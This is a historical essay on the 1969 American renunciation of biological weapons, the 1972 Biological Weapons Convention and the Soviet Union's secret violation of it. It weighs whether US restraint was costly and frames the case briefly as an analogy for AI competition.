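# The American renunciation of biological weapons and the secret Soviet program: was the side that complied harmed, and what follows for AI?

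## The American renunciation, the 1972 treaty and the Soviet violation in outline

In November 1969 the United States, which had run a biological weapons program since 1943, announced that it would give up those weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. In April 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which banned such weapons for every state that joined, on the same day. By then the Soviet Union had decided to enlarge its own secret program, and it went on to build the largest one any country has ever had. Historians and officials have argued ever since over whether the United States was harmed by its restraint. A similar question now arises about artificial intelligence, where a country or company that holds back may face a rival that only pretends to.

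### What biological weapons are

A biological weapon consists of a living microorganism or virus meant to cause disease in people, animals or plants, and the means to deliver it. A toxin is a nonliving poison made by a living organism. American officials spent the winter of 1969–70 arguing over whether to class toxins as biological or chemical. President Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, wanted to class them as chemicals because he considered the ability to replicate the defining trait of a biological agent. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) collects and summarizes declassified papers, including his memorandum.

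DuBridge's criterion explains most of the difference between biological weapons and nuclear or chemical ones. A nuclear weapon destroys at once, and nerve gas can kill within minutes. A microbe has to multiply inside the body first, so nobody falls ill until after an incubation period of days or, for some diseases, weeks. A commander who used such a weapon could expect no effect on that day's fighting, and the side under attack might mistake the outbreak for a natural one. The area affected is also uncertain. A planner can calculate fairly well what a nuclear explosion of a given size will destroy, but how far a released microbe spreads depends on the weather and the population's immunity.

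Some agents, such as smallpox and plague, are also contagious, while anthrax hardly ever passes from one person to another. An accident in the Soviet program in the late 1930s involved both incubation and contagion. Abram Berlin, deputy director of the Red Army's biological institute, unknowingly infected himself with plague while working on a vaccine. He felt well enough to travel to Moscow to report on his progress, and he infected two other people there. All three died, according to Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, and the authorities moved the institute to an island far from the capital.

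### The 1925 Geneva Protocol

Before 1972 the only general rule on biological weapons was the Geneva Protocol. Governments signed it in June 1925, with the gas attacks of the First World War in mind, and it entered into force in February 1928. It prohibited the use of poison gas in war and extended that prohibition to "bacteriological methods of warfare". It did not prohibit parties from developing, manufacturing or stockpiling biological weapons.

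The ban on use was limited because the parties agreed to be bound "as between themselves". Zanders (2026), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, draws two consequences from this phrase. A party owed nothing to a state that had not joined, to a colony or to an insurgent army. And because the Protocol worked as a contract, a party attacked with biological weapons could respond with biological weapons. Several governments stated this in formal reservations when they ratified. The Protocol was therefore roughly a promise not to use the weapons first, which left states room to deter an attack by threatening to answer with the same type of weapon (in-kind deterrence).

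The Soviet defense commissar, Kliment Voroshilov, stated that position in a speech of February 1938. He affirmed that the Soviet Union adhered to the ban, but added that if its enemies used such methods, it was "fully prepared" to use them on the aggressor's own soil. According to Zilinskas, the Kremlin regarded this as a gross indiscretion because it implied that the Soviet Union already had such weapons.

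The United States signed the Protocol in 1925, but the Senate did not consent to ratification until December 1974. No treaty therefore bound the United States on biological weapons when Nixon made his decision, though the Protocol may have acquired some force as customary international law.

### The American arsenal and its end

By 1969 the American program had five agents for use against people. Two were lethal, the bacteria that cause anthrax and tularemia. The other three were meant to incapacitate, making most victims very ill but killing relatively few. These were the bacteria that cause brucellosis and Q fever and the virus that causes Venezuelan equine encephalitis. The program also had two toxins, the lethal botulinum toxin and an incapacitating one from staphylococcus bacteria, and fungal diseases of wheat and rice for use against crops. The work centered on Fort Detrick in Maryland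 for research, Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas for production, and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah for testing.

According to the papers that Wampler summarizes, the inventory of stocks for destruction included 220 pounds of anthrax. A staff memorandum from December 1969 listed 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin and a few hundred pounds of staphylococcal toxin, and described the whole toxin program as not large.

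Nixon ordered a review of chemical and biological weapons policy in May 1969 and received the result on November 10. On November 25 he announced that the United States would renounce "any form of deadly biological weapons that either kill or incapacitate" (quoted in *Biological warfare*, Issues in Science and Technology). His main reasons were that the weapons were unpredictable and that the country had other means of deterrence. He renounced only the first use of chemical weapons and kept the stocks. In February 1970 he extended the biological renunciation to toxins, whether made by living organisms or by chemists, although the Joint Chiefs of Staff had wanted to keep that option open.

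The written order limited future work to defense, meaning vaccines, drugs, detectors and protection, but it deliberately allowed study of offensive uses where defense required it. Nobody can design a vaccine or a detector without some idea of what it must work against. The same difficulty arose in the treaty.

The Army destroyed the stockpile in 1971 and 1972. American and foreign reporters watched the disposal, Zilinskas notes, and the government handed Fort Detrick's weapons laboratories over to cancer research. The destruction was nearly complete, but in 1975 a Senate committee under Frank Church, which was investigating the intelligence agencies, revealed that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had kept a small store of agents and toxins against President Nixon's order. One inventory from a CIA building included 100 grams of anthrax. The breach was embarrassing, though the store was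 tiny compared with the arsenal the Army had destroyed.

### What the treaty required

Britain had proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone in July 1969, some months before Nixon spoke. The Soviet Union objected. It wanted chemical and biological weapons in one instrument, as in 1925, and its representative warned that a separate biological treaty might intensify the chemical arms race. The American reply was that many states kept chemical weapons as a deterrent and would not soon give them up, so the easier ban should not wait for the harder one. The talks stood still through 1970. Then, on March 30, 1971, the Soviet Union and its allies changed position and introduced a draft limited to biological weapons and toxins, and by August the two powers had submitted identical texts. These dates come from the narrative that accompanies the treaty text in the U.S. Department of State's *Convention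 on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological...*

In December 1971 the United Nations General Assembly commended the text by 110 votes to none. France abstained, in part because it found the international controls inadequate. China, which had taken no part in the negotiations, called the treaty a "sham". The BWC opened for signature on April 10, 1972, and entered into force on March 26, 1975. The United Nations disarmament office (UNODA) describes it in *Biological Weapons Convention* as the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction.

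Article I contains the treaty's main prohibitions. Each party agrees never to develop, make, store or otherwise acquire a biological agent or toxin of a type or in a quantity that has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A second clause bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile ends. Whether an activity is allowed depends on its purpose, and the article includes no list of forbidden organisms or limit on quantities. A laboratory may therefore grow a dangerous bacterium to make a vaccine, but growing the same bacterium to fill bombs violates the treaty.

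The large advantage of this drafting is that the ban automatically covers organisms that nobody had thought of, or could have made, in 1972. But an observer who finds an organism must also establish what it is for before he can show a violation, and much of the equipment and knowledge is dual use, serving both peaceful and military purposes. The treaty also does not list research among the prohibited activities.

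Article II gave each party nine months from entry into force to destroy its weapons or divert them to peaceful purposes. For the original parties the deadline fell on December 26, 1975, and the heads of all American federal departments certified compliance as of that date. (The Church committee held its hearings on the CIA's store in September, so the treaty's own deadline had not yet passed, though the president's order was by then more than five years old.)

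The BWC gave a party that suspected another of cheating two remedies. Article V commits the parties to consult one another and cooperate in solving any problems. Article VI allows a party to lodge a complaint with the United Nations Security Council, with whatever evidence it has, and commits all parties to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. But the Soviet Union was a permanent member of the Council with a veto, as were the United States, Britain, France and, from late 1971, China, so any of the five could block an investigation of itself. Article VII, which promises help to a party endangered by a violation, also depends on a Council decision.

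Nothing else in the treaty would have revealed a violation. The BWC of 1972 contained no verification measures, meaning agreed methods, such as declarations and inspections, by which parties check that others are keeping a treaty. It set up no inspectorate and did not require parties to report what they possessed or open their laboratories to anyone. A later section discusses the negotiators' reasons for this, some of which were better than others.

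In Article I of the BWC, each state undertakes "never in any circumstances" to produce biological weapons. Zanders contrasts the Geneva Protocol of 1925, a contract, with the BWC, under which each state commits itself separately and is not released by another party's violation. An American president who learned of Soviet cheating therefore could not lawfully have resumed production in response. He could have withdrawn from the treaty under Article XIII, which allows a state to leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. The notice must say what the events were.

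### The Soviet program and the three readings

The Soviet program was older than the American one, having been established by a secret decree in 1928, the year the Geneva Protocol came into force. It continued through the Second World War and grew afterward. By the late 1960s it was small beside the nuclear and chemical programs and, by one participant's account, so unproductive that the military command considered closing it. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion at the end of 1971, a few months after Soviet diplomats had agreed to the text of the ban. Zilinskas, who wrote the standard history of the program with Leitenberg, dates the underlying decision only to between 1969 and 1971, since the documents remain classified. Much of the new work was done under the Ministry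 of Defense's 15th Directorate by Biopreparat, an organization that passed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. The treaty came into force in March 1975, and from then on the whole program violated it. An outbreak of anthrax in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979 aroused Western suspicion, which Soviet officials met with denials. The director of one of the main institutes defected to Britain in October 1989. American and British leaders then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private to end the program, and he denied that it existed. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, publicly admitted that it had. Russian officials have since gone back on the admission. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's book, Moscow's position is that no offensive program ever existed.

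Memoranda, options papers and inventories document the American decision. Evidence about the Soviet decision comes mainly from defectors, interviews with scientists who lacked the clearance to see high-level decisions, and a limited set of Central Committee papers from the program's last years. Claims about what the Soviet Union built are therefore better supported than claims about why it built it.

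Asymmetric compliance occurs when one party keeps an agreement and another secretly breaks it. The BWC between 1975 and 1992 is about as clear a case as history offers. The CIA's store slightly complicates the American record, and during the three years between signature and entry into force, the Soviet expansion betrayed the treaty's purpose but did not yet breach a binding obligation. Overall, though, the United States dismantled its weapons in front of reporters while the Soviet Union built new factories under civilian cover.

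People who accept these facts disagree about what they mean. Some hold that the United States gave up nothing it needed, because biological weapons had little military value for a country with a nuclear arsenal, and that the Soviet Union mostly wasted its money. Others hold that restraint left the United States exposed to Soviet weapons that it did not know about and could neither match nor defend against. Still others think the United States was right to give up the weapons but wrong to accept a ban that nobody could check.

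## The case that the United States gave up nothing it needed

The officials who recommended renunciation in 1969 did not think of it as a sacrifice. Most believed that biological weapons could do almost nothing for a country with a large nuclear arsenal, and that keeping them did the United States political harm. They worked this out in secret over about six months. In their papers, many of which are now open, they mostly gave each other the same reasons that Nixon gave the public, along with some that he left out.

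### The review of 1969

Defense Secretary Melvin Laird prompted the review. On April 30, 1969, he wrote to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, that he was increasingly concerned about the chemical and biological programs, the policy behind them and the government's "public posture" on both. He wanted the National Security Council (NSC), where the president and his senior officials settle defense and foreign policy, to consider the matter immediately.

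Laird expected criticism, and there had already been a good deal of it. Wright (1990), in *Preventing a Biological Arms Race*, traces it to American forces' use of herbicides and tear gas on a massive scale in Vietnam, a 1967 petition to President Johnson signed by thousands of scientists, and a major accident caused by nerve gas testing at Dugway. In the summer of 1969 a Senate committee voted to cut the entire $16 million for offensive chemical and biological research.

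Kissinger agreed with Laird, got Nixon's approval, and on May 28 ordered a study in *National Security Study Memorandum 59* (NSSM 59; Kissinger, 1969). He asked the departments what threat the country faced, when it might want to use such weapons itself, what the research was for, and how to treat agents classed as non-lethal, such as tear gas and defoliants. He wanted the answer by September 5.

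The Pentagon was late with its part of the review, and Kissinger had to move the deadline to October 5. The State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a dated list of the review's papers, includes Laird's instruction to Warren Nutter, the official in charge, to gather the views of every interested part of the department. Laird added by hand that he had requested the study himself and was "most interested in it". The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted to keep a full biological capability, but the civilians in Laird's office recommended giving up everything except research and development for defense.

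The scientists had less trouble agreeing. The President's Science Advisory Committee finished its own study that summer and recommended that the United States renounce all offensive biological warfare, stop buying material for it, destroy the stocks and never build new ones. According to Wampler's summary of the memorandum, DuBridge sent these findings to Kissinger on October 22 with his endorsement and urged wide publicity for any decision to stop, because earlier policy had left a "large reservoir of skepticism, cynicism, and incredulity". Matthew Meselson, a biologist who had been Kissinger's colleague at Harvard, also sent him studies arguing that the weapons carried high risks and had little use. A group that had met to discuss the review wanted a comprehensive study and debate before the administration announced any position, according to an August 25 letter to Kissinger in the Meselson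 CBW Archive (1969).

On October 30 the senior officials below cabinet rank met in the White House Situation Room for ninety minutes. The minutes, the National Security Council's *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969), show Kissinger reducing a paper with eleven issues to a few choices. On biological weapons he saw three:

1. Keep a full capability, including lethal agents, for deterrence and retaliation, with the option of using them first.
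2. Keep only the incapacitating agents.
3. Keep only research and development, either for both offense and defense or for defense alone.

Only Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, representing the Joint Chiefs of Staff (JCS), defended the first. The State Department had not yet taken a formal position, but its representative, Ronald Spiers, said that it would oppose the Joint Chiefs. In the typed summary that National Security Council staff prepared for the meeting, the Defense Department recommended defensive research only and all other agencies agreed, to which someone added "except JCS" by hand.

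A revised report followed on November 10, and Nixon chaired a meeting of the full NSC on November 18. Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, briefed it on Soviet chemical and biological warfare. According to the State Department, the discussion was mainly about chemical weapons, the Geneva Protocol, tear gas and herbicides, which suggests that the question of biological weapons was nearly settled by then. A week later Kissinger signed the memorandum conveying Nixon's decision, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), or NSDM 35. In it, Nixon ended the offensive program, directed Laird to propose how to dispose of the stocks, and associated the United States with the "principles and objectives" of the British draft treaty.

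### Why a nuclear power had no use for them

The core of the argument was that biological retaliation would be slow. After an enemy's biological attack, the United States would have to detect it, deliver a counterattack, and wait for people to fall ill. Kissinger listed these delays on October 30 as the case against a lethal capability. In the notes he brought with him, the National Security Council's *Talking Points Prepared for the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, his staff had called deterrence and retaliation with biological weapons "doubtful at best".

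The staff also counted the weapons' unpredictability against them. Lethal agents were in practice weapons against whole populations, and they would add nothing to the nuclear weapons the country already had for that purpose. The staff concluded that lethal agents had "no clearly defined military utility".

Spiers could imagine using biological weapons first in some extreme case, almost as a strategic weapon, but thought the United States would then be using nuclear weapons too. Kissinger asked why anyone would need both. Vannoy answered that it depended on how much destruction one wanted, and gave Western Europe as an example. Kissinger then asked whether an epidemic there could be kept from spreading east.

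The case for the incapacitating agents was slightly better. Vannoy described an island that American troops might want to take, where an agent could give the defenders a high fever within two to four days and keep them in bed for a week or more. He conceded that some people would die, possibly children, the elderly and the already ill. Vincent McRae, from the White House science office, objected that there was little data on how well this would work even on an island. The NSC staff thought the agents might be useful against an unprepared enemy that could not escalate, by which it meant forces in the "third world", but only if the United States was willing to strike first, a policy few officials wanted to defend in public.

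The same officials kept chemical weapons because they thought retaliation in kind could help on the battlefield. Nerve gas works quickly, and an army under gas attack has to fight in masks and heavy protective clothing. If it can answer with gas, it forces the attacker to do the same, which takes away part of the attacker's advantage. The staff had doubts about this too, and asked how likely a war with gas but without nuclear weapons really was. But the argument at least made military sense, and nobody could make a comparable one for anthrax.

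The case also rested on the risk that poorer countries would get biological weapons. At the Review Group meeting on October 30, Kissinger asked whether a state could get them before it could get nuclear ones, and everyone agreed that it could. Wright quotes an observer who had argued in 1964 that cheap weapons of mass destruction would do less to strengthen the great powers than to give dozens of weak countries great destructive capability. Great powers gain from keeping war expensive, and Han Swyter, a former Defense Department adviser, made the same point at a National Academy of Sciences symposium that month. He said that if these weapons spread, the United States would lose part of the advantage that its nuclear and conventional forces gave it. A large American program gave other countries reason to think the weapons were worth having. Kissinger seems to have had something similar in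 mind when he remarked that high-level interest in a weapon sometimes raises its priority, and that the low priority of the biological program was already a form of tacit arms control.

This last argument is harder to test than the others. If it is right, some states did not build biological weapons because the United States stopped, and a decision not to build weapons leaves little evidence. It is also the strongest claim, since it would mean that the United States gained security by renouncing them.

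### Why the answer did not depend on Moscow

If the Soviet Union had no biological weapons, the United States had no biological attack to deter. If the Soviet Union had many and used them, the United States would find out days later, and a biological response would take days more to work, whereas it could use nuclear weapons at once. On the officials' premises, American biological weapons made no useful difference in either case. Giving them up was what game theorists call a dominant choice, one that is better whatever the other side does, so the United States could stop first and ask for nothing in return.

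The officials needed such an argument because they knew very little about the Soviet program. Edward Proctor of the CIA told the meeting that the agency had no information on Soviet plans and that what it did have was ambiguous at best. It had seen Warsaw Pact exercises with chemical weapons but none with biological ones. Henry Loomis, of the government's information agency, pointed out that this proved little, since biological weapons were best used clandestinely, which would not require field exercises. Kissinger mentioned a Czech chemist who had told him of a major effort, though he was unsure whether the man meant chemical or biological weapons. The NSC staff wrote that no nation was known to consider biological weapons an important part of its security. That was probably close to true of the Soviet Union in 1969, when its program was small and unproductive. The judgment was out of date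 within about two years, and an American review in February 1971 still found the intelligence on the Soviet and Chinese programs inadequate.

The same reasoning changed how the officials looked at a treaty. Vannoy said that the United States had "zero capability" of finding out, without on-site inspections, whether another country could produce the weapons, and Proctor agreed. This would have been a decisive objection to the British draft if the United States had meant to keep its own arsenal for as long as others kept theirs. William Cargo of the State Department observed that it mattered less if the United States was going to limit itself to research anyway. His colleague Richard Pedersen concluded that, after a unilateral decision, the United States could judge the treaty by what it would gain from it. Kissinger liked the point and noted that other governments might not know that the United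 States had already decided.

The argument assumed that the United States would keep nuclear weapons in quantity, which it did, though the Joint Chiefs worried about what would happen if a strict nuclear agreement took them away. Kissinger's notes also offered some reassurance in case the judgment proved wrong. With a research base and the existing plant "in readiness", the country could quickly resume making agents. Spiers estimated that starting from scratch would take two to three years. But in July 1970 Laird proposed to hand over the Pine Bluff production plant and the Fort Detrick laboratories to the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, which removed the quick way back. The main argument, that the weapons were useless, did not depend on this fallback, but an official who had been persuaded by it in October no longer had it the following summer.

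### Tear gas, nerve gas and publicity

The administration also wanted to protect its chemical weapons. NSDM 35 began by directing officials to stop using the term "chemical and biological warfare" and to refer instead to a Chemical Warfare Program and a Biological Research Program. Laird had been pressing for this change since the summer, correctly arguing that the old term lumped together two separate things. The separation was also convenient, because people's disgust at germ warfare would attach less easily to the stockpile of some 30,000 tons of chemical agents, which the United States intended to keep except for the mustard gas that Laird's office wanted to destroy.

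Vietnam mattered more. NSDM 35 exempted tear gas and herbicides, the two kinds of chemical that American forces were using there, from the promise not to use chemical weapons first. Nixon later sent the Geneva Protocol to the Senate with a statement that it did not cover them. The United Nations General Assembly adopted a Swedish resolution that took the opposite view, and according to Wright only the United States, Australia and Portugal voted against it.

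The officials knew this position was awkward. American diplomats had defended tear gas as a humanitarian measure, and on October 30 Vannoy asked whether saving the lives of American soldiers might count as humanitarian. Kissinger replied that the word usually referred to the victim. When Spiers said he found such talk distasteful, Kissinger agreed and called it hypocritical. Kissinger also asked whether the United States could ratify the Protocol with a secret reservation about tear gas, and everyone at the meeting agreed it could not.

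The decision also offered Nixon a chance to win political credit. According to the diary of H. R. Haldeman, his chief of staff, which Wampler cites, Nixon had Kissinger brief the White House staff about it. Nixon wanted them to understand that Johnson could never have got such a thing done, and he thought that it "gives our house liberals something to think about". In December DuBridge recommended good publicity for the destruction of the stocks and a policy to answer the critics of tear gas and herbicides.

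Wright could not find the precise reasons for the decision, but thought it might in part have been a compromise in which Nixon gave up the weapons with the least military use to satisfy critics and kept the chemicals he was using in Vietnam. The declassified papers support this to a fair degree. This more cynical account agrees with the official one that the weapons Nixon gave up had little value, so it does not weaken the case that the United States gave up nothing it needed.

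The motives raise a different doubt, because people who want to be rid of a weapon have an incentive to find it useless. The NSC staff considered the political consequences of keeping biological weapons "unacceptable" and may have judged the benefits less generously for that reason. Vannoy complained that the paper needed a better balance of pros and cons. McRae's remark about the lack of data also applied in both directions, since nobody had shown that the agents would work on an island or that they would fail. But the staff's argument about delay did not rest on field data. It rested on incubation periods, which are a matter of biology that no weapons designer could have eliminated.

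### Closing the toxin loophole

Nixon's statement of November 25 did not mention toxins. Within weeks the *New York Times* reported on the departments' dispute over how to classify them, and members of Congress began asking about it. The classification mattered because the United States had kept the right to retaliate with chemical weapons. If toxins counted as chemical weapons, the Army could keep its botulinum cartridges and make more.

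Several officials were ready to take that route. Michael Guhin, who handled the subject for Kissinger, advised him on December 18 to affirm that toxins were chemicals and to judge them by their usefulness as chemical weapons. He noted that the Joint Chiefs themselves thought only the incapacitating toxin worth further research. On December 31 Kissinger ordered a separate study of toxins, NSSM 85. In January a paper called "What Policy for Toxins?" circulated privately outside the government. It is one of the key documents in the Meselson CBW Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969*.

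On February 12, 1970, Laird's deputy, David Packard, reported that the United States did not yet have the technical ability to make toxins by chemistry. It could make them only by growing the organisms that produce them, which is also how biological weapons are made. A toxin program would therefore have needed the same kind of plants and skills that Nixon had just promised to give up. Kissinger had pointed out the previous October that without intrusive inspection the United States could not tell whether a foreign plant was making biological weapons, let alone whether the purpose was offensive or defensive. Foreign governments would have had the same trouble judging Pine Bluff, and more reason to be suspicious, because the plant had been built to make weapons.

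Packard's memorandum pointed toward continued research on chemical synthesis, so that the country might one day make toxins without growing anything, but NSDM 44, Nixon's order of February 20, banned production by either method. By banning the laboratory route as well, he removed the need for anyone to ask how a given toxin had been made. The United States lost a small stock that its own commanders did not rate highly. In return the November promise became much easier to believe, at least for those inclined to believe it. (Soviet officials, as it turned out, were not among them.)

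By the middle of 1970, the agencies agreed on all phases of the plan for destroying the agents and weapons, as Guhin told Kissinger in *Memorandum From Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff*.

### The offensive research that remained

The officials had argued in October over how much offensive study a defensive program should include. Vannoy said nobody could test defenses without offensive weapons. Kissinger asked whether that made defensive research alone pointless, and Vannoy said yes. Others looked for a line between offensive and defensive research. Proctor suggested that a defensive program would not prepare for mass production, and McRae would have left out engineering development. Nutter thought the line would be hard to draw.

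Spiers thought there was a consensus for defensive research with just enough offensive work to support it. But when Kissinger asked whether offensive research for defensive purposes would be consistent with the British draft treaty, Spiers said it would not. NSDM 35 adopted the consensus anyway. Wright points out that under the memorandum's wording, whether research was allowed depended on its motive rather than its product.

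A country that trusts itself can live with such a rule, but is less comfortable when another country applies it. Even inside the American government, people were unsure what the rule covered. In July 1970 Guhin wrote to Kissinger that there was no clear understanding of whether the new policy required any secret biological research, citing Kissinger's own statements as part of the evidence. He recommended that the annual review include any classified programs. The first review, in February 1971, identified only one subject that might need to stay secret, the characteristics of warning systems, because an enemy who knew them might get around the systems.

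### The vulnerability of American cities

The case is weakest on whether the weapons worked, because American tests gave strong reason to think they did. A review in Issues in Science and Technology describes Nixon as ending the program just as it reached fruition after twenty-five years. Wampler quotes Jeanne Guillemin, a sociologist who studied the program, on mock attacks its staff staged with imitation agents in the New York subway, at Washington's National Airport and in several states. Loomis told the October meeting that American experiments indicated biological weapons would be extremely effective inside certain large buildings. Vannoy said they would be highly effective against a civilian population, and nobody disagreed. The NSC staff accepted that a small amount of agent could infect hundreds of square miles and that a secret attack might kill large segments of the American population.

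This is compatible with the claim that the weapons had no military utility, because their usefulness depends on what the user wants. A commander needs to disable a particular enemy unit by a particular day, but an attacker who only wants many people in a city to fall ill can tolerate delay and the agent's drift.

The tests showed that the United States was vulnerable, but not that an American arsenal would make it less so. The staff replied that the country would probably detect neither the attack nor the attacker, so nothing could be done outside public health and perhaps better warning devices. A stock of anthrax in Arkansas cannot deter someone who expects never to be identified. If the attacker were identified, the president could threaten him with nuclear weapons, and the anthrax would still be unnecessary. Uncertainty about an outbreak's origin would make a nuclear threat hard to believe,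 but it would also stop a president from answering with biological weapons.

The vulnerability even strengthens the argument about cheap weapons, because the better biological weapons work against cities, the more a rich country with many cities gains if other states never adopt them.

The reply could not protect anybody. It left protection entirely to vaccines, detectors, public health and intelligence, and the officials who relied on these did not make them a priority. Laird's plan of July 1970 cut biological research and development from about $20 million a year to $10 million. Some of the earlier money had paid for offensive work, so the cut does not measure how much defense lost. But according to the argument for renunciation, only defense mattered against a secret attack, and there is no sign in these papers that anyone proposed spending more on it.

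## The case that restraint left the United States exposed

Only the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the biological arsenal. Their chairman, General Earle Wheeler, made the case to Nixon at the NSC meeting of November 18, 1969 (minutes reprinted in Mauroni 2014, *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*). Without claiming that the weapons were very good, he argued that they were cheap, that the country could not get them back quickly once it gave them up, and that nobody in the room knew what the Soviet Union had.

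### What Wheeler told the president

Wheeler said, "We don't know what the Soviets have, but they are interested." Helms, the CIA director, had planned to open his briefing by admitting that American knowledge of Soviet capabilities and intentions was very limited. Nixon said he hoped that "we know more about ours than about theirs".

Wheeler weighed this unknown against a cost of $7 million a year for agents and delivery systems. The plant at Pine Bluff could start production in 30 days, but if the government closed it, reopening it would take two to three years. It was also the only such program in what he called the free world, so no ally could supply what the United States gave up. The stocks were small, "in terms of pounds, not tons", and he claimed only a modest ability to retaliate. He valued the program as a deterrent, because without biological weapons a president who faced a biological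 attack would have to respond with massive conventional force or with nuclear weapons, which might bring nuclear retaliation. He summed up the Chiefs' position as low cost, catastrophe if the country could not respond, and difficulty in verifying what an enemy had.

This is an argument for insurance. It holds even if the Soviet Union probably has no biological weapons and an American reply would probably work badly, as long as the premium is small and the possible loss is enormous. The officials who favored renunciation thought an American arsenal would make no useful difference whatever Moscow did, but Wheeler thought it would if Moscow attacked with biological weapons and the threat of nuclear retaliation was too dangerous to carry out.

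The American nuclear threat might also shrink. Admiral Vannoy had told the Review Group in October that the United States might face a strong Soviet biological capability with nothing to match it if the two countries agreed on strict nuclear limits. Soviet and American negotiators had opened talks on strategic nuclear arms in Helsinki the day before Wheeler spoke, so such an agreement was a real possibility.

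The time needed to rebuild probably matters more than the price. Biological agents decay, and the National Security Council staff noted that the Army had to replenish its stocks every year and had stopped doing so during the review. American readiness therefore depended mostly on the plant and its workers. According to the National Security Council minutes of October 30, Vannoy did not think commercial factories could take over, because the work had special control and packaging requirements. He granted that converting them might save some time in a war, but he expected a delivery system to be as hard to develop as the agents.

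A country can live with a delay of two or three years in rebuilding its weapons if it can see its rival rearming and start at the same time. Vannoy and the CIA's representative agreed that the United States could not see this without inspectors on the ground. The delay was therefore more dangerous, because the country would not know when to start rebuilding. This is the strongest part of the case for exposure, and the argument about incubation periods does not answer it.

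### How the Chiefs lost, and what they kept

The others at the meeting argued against biological weapons as a deterrent. DuBridge, the science adviser, estimated perhaps two weeks of incubation after an attack and then two more weeks to retaliate. Laird, the defense secretary, said that biological warfare "does not have a deterrent quality".

Wheeler had better support for keeping chemical weapons than for keeping biological ones. He said nobody had ever started using gas against a nation that also had it, and he cited Italian attacks in Africa and Egyptian attacks in Yemen as attacks on countries without it. He offered no such record for biological weapons. He also argued that a side able to retaliate with gas could force the attacker to take the same precautions. This applied less well to germs, because the NSC staff thought troops could protect themselves against germs more easily than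 against gas.

Wheeler gave way soon after DuBridge had spoken and before Laird did. He said the Chiefs did not feel as strongly about biological as about chemical weapons, and would like a minimal research program "pointed to defense". He may have been protecting chemical weapons, which he cared about more. Laird then warned that the country was about to lose its chemical capability, and complained that people who opposed biological warfare opposed chemical warfare too. Whatever Wheeler's reason, it is hard to claim that Nixon overrode firm military advice. But Wheeler's retreat does not weaken the insurance argument, since nobody had shown that the premium was too high or that the United States could find out what the Soviet Union was doing.

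Mauroni, who directed an Air Force center for the study of unconventional weapons, makes a broader case than Wheeler did. He thinks chemical and biological weapons offered a buffer between conventional and nuclear war and helped American forces that expected to fight larger armies, and he calls it naive to suppose that a world without them would be safer. By Wampler's account, a retired head of the American biological program made a bolder claim in 1964, that spreading brucellosis bacteria over the Soviet Union could stop a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. Brucellosis often takes weeks to cause symptoms, so it might have been too slow to stop an invasion already under way.

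DuBridge accepted part of the argument for a buffer, since he thought it would be better to turn to chemical weapons than to nuclear ones. That view supports Nixon's policy, which kept chemical weapons. Mauroni answers that Congress and others continued to treat chemical and biological weapons as one subject even though Nixon had separated them, and that this hurt the effort to modernize the chemical arsenal.

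If he is right, giving up biological weapons also weakened the American chemical deterrent. Congress did resist new chemical weapons. Hamm (1986), in *U.S. Chemical Weapons Are Needed to Deter Moscow's Poison Arsenal*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, described a coming "showdown vote" over a new type of chemical shell that was safer to move and store. Congress had withheld $21.7 million for producing it until October of that year. But opposition to nerve gas began before Nixon's decision, with the Dugway accident and the Vietnam War, and much of it would probably have continued even if he had kept the biological program.

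### The accusations of the 1980s

For several years after the BWC came into force, the argument that restraint had left the United States exposed had little support, because nobody could point to a Soviet violation until the Sverdlovsk outbreak of 1979. In January 1984 President Reagan sent Congress a report charging the Soviet Union with violating arms control agreements, including the BWC, and his administration repeated the charge in later reports.

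Officials criticized the treaty itself as well as Soviet conduct, testifying that nobody could verify it and that it had created false confidence. Shulman (1986) reported in *Military Spending Spurs Interest In Research on Biological Weapons* that one of the administration's witnesses before a House subcommittee was Douglas Feith, who had worked on negotiations policy at the Pentagon.

Wheeler worried that the United States would have nothing to answer with. A separate complaint is that a treaty can create false confidence. On this view, a government that believes a treaty has removed a threat will spend less on vaccines and detectors and give its intelligence agencies less reason to look for violations. Officials who negotiated the agreement may also be slow to accept evidence that it has failed. The argument implies that even a country with no use for biological weapons can lose by signing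 a ban.

The administration was right on the main point, and the Soviet denials were false. But American officials had far less evidence than they needed to persuade people who distrusted Reagan, and they did not know how large the program was until a director of one of its institutes defected in 1989.

### How critics used the Soviet admission

After Boris Yeltsin admitted the Soviet program in 1992, critics of arms control had a proven case to cite against later agreements. Some officials had foreseen this kind of problem in 1969, when Kissinger's paper for the NSC meeting recorded the objection that endorsing the British draft might weaken American resistance to unverifiable provisions in other arms control proposals.

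The next large test was the treaty banning chemical weapons. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), the record of a hearing held that April, lists Feith among the witnesses. The chemical treaty created an inspectorate, so anyone citing the Soviet precedent against it had to argue that inspectors would fail, because a closed government can keep them away from the right building and much of the equipment also has peaceful uses. The Soviet case could not prove that, because no inspectors had ever worked under the BWC.

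The same dispute came back over the BWC itself. In July 2001 the administration of George W. Bush refused to sign a protocol that would have added monitoring to the treaty. Wampler records that it doubted anyone could verify compliance, and it feared the protocol would put American defensive research and companies' confidential information at risk. While the protocol was still under discussion, Koch testified to a House subcommittee as a Pentagon official. In that testimony, *The Biological Weapons Convention*, she too said that the usual verification tools had limited use against biological weapons, but she supported the protocol because more openness would strengthen confidence that parties were complying.

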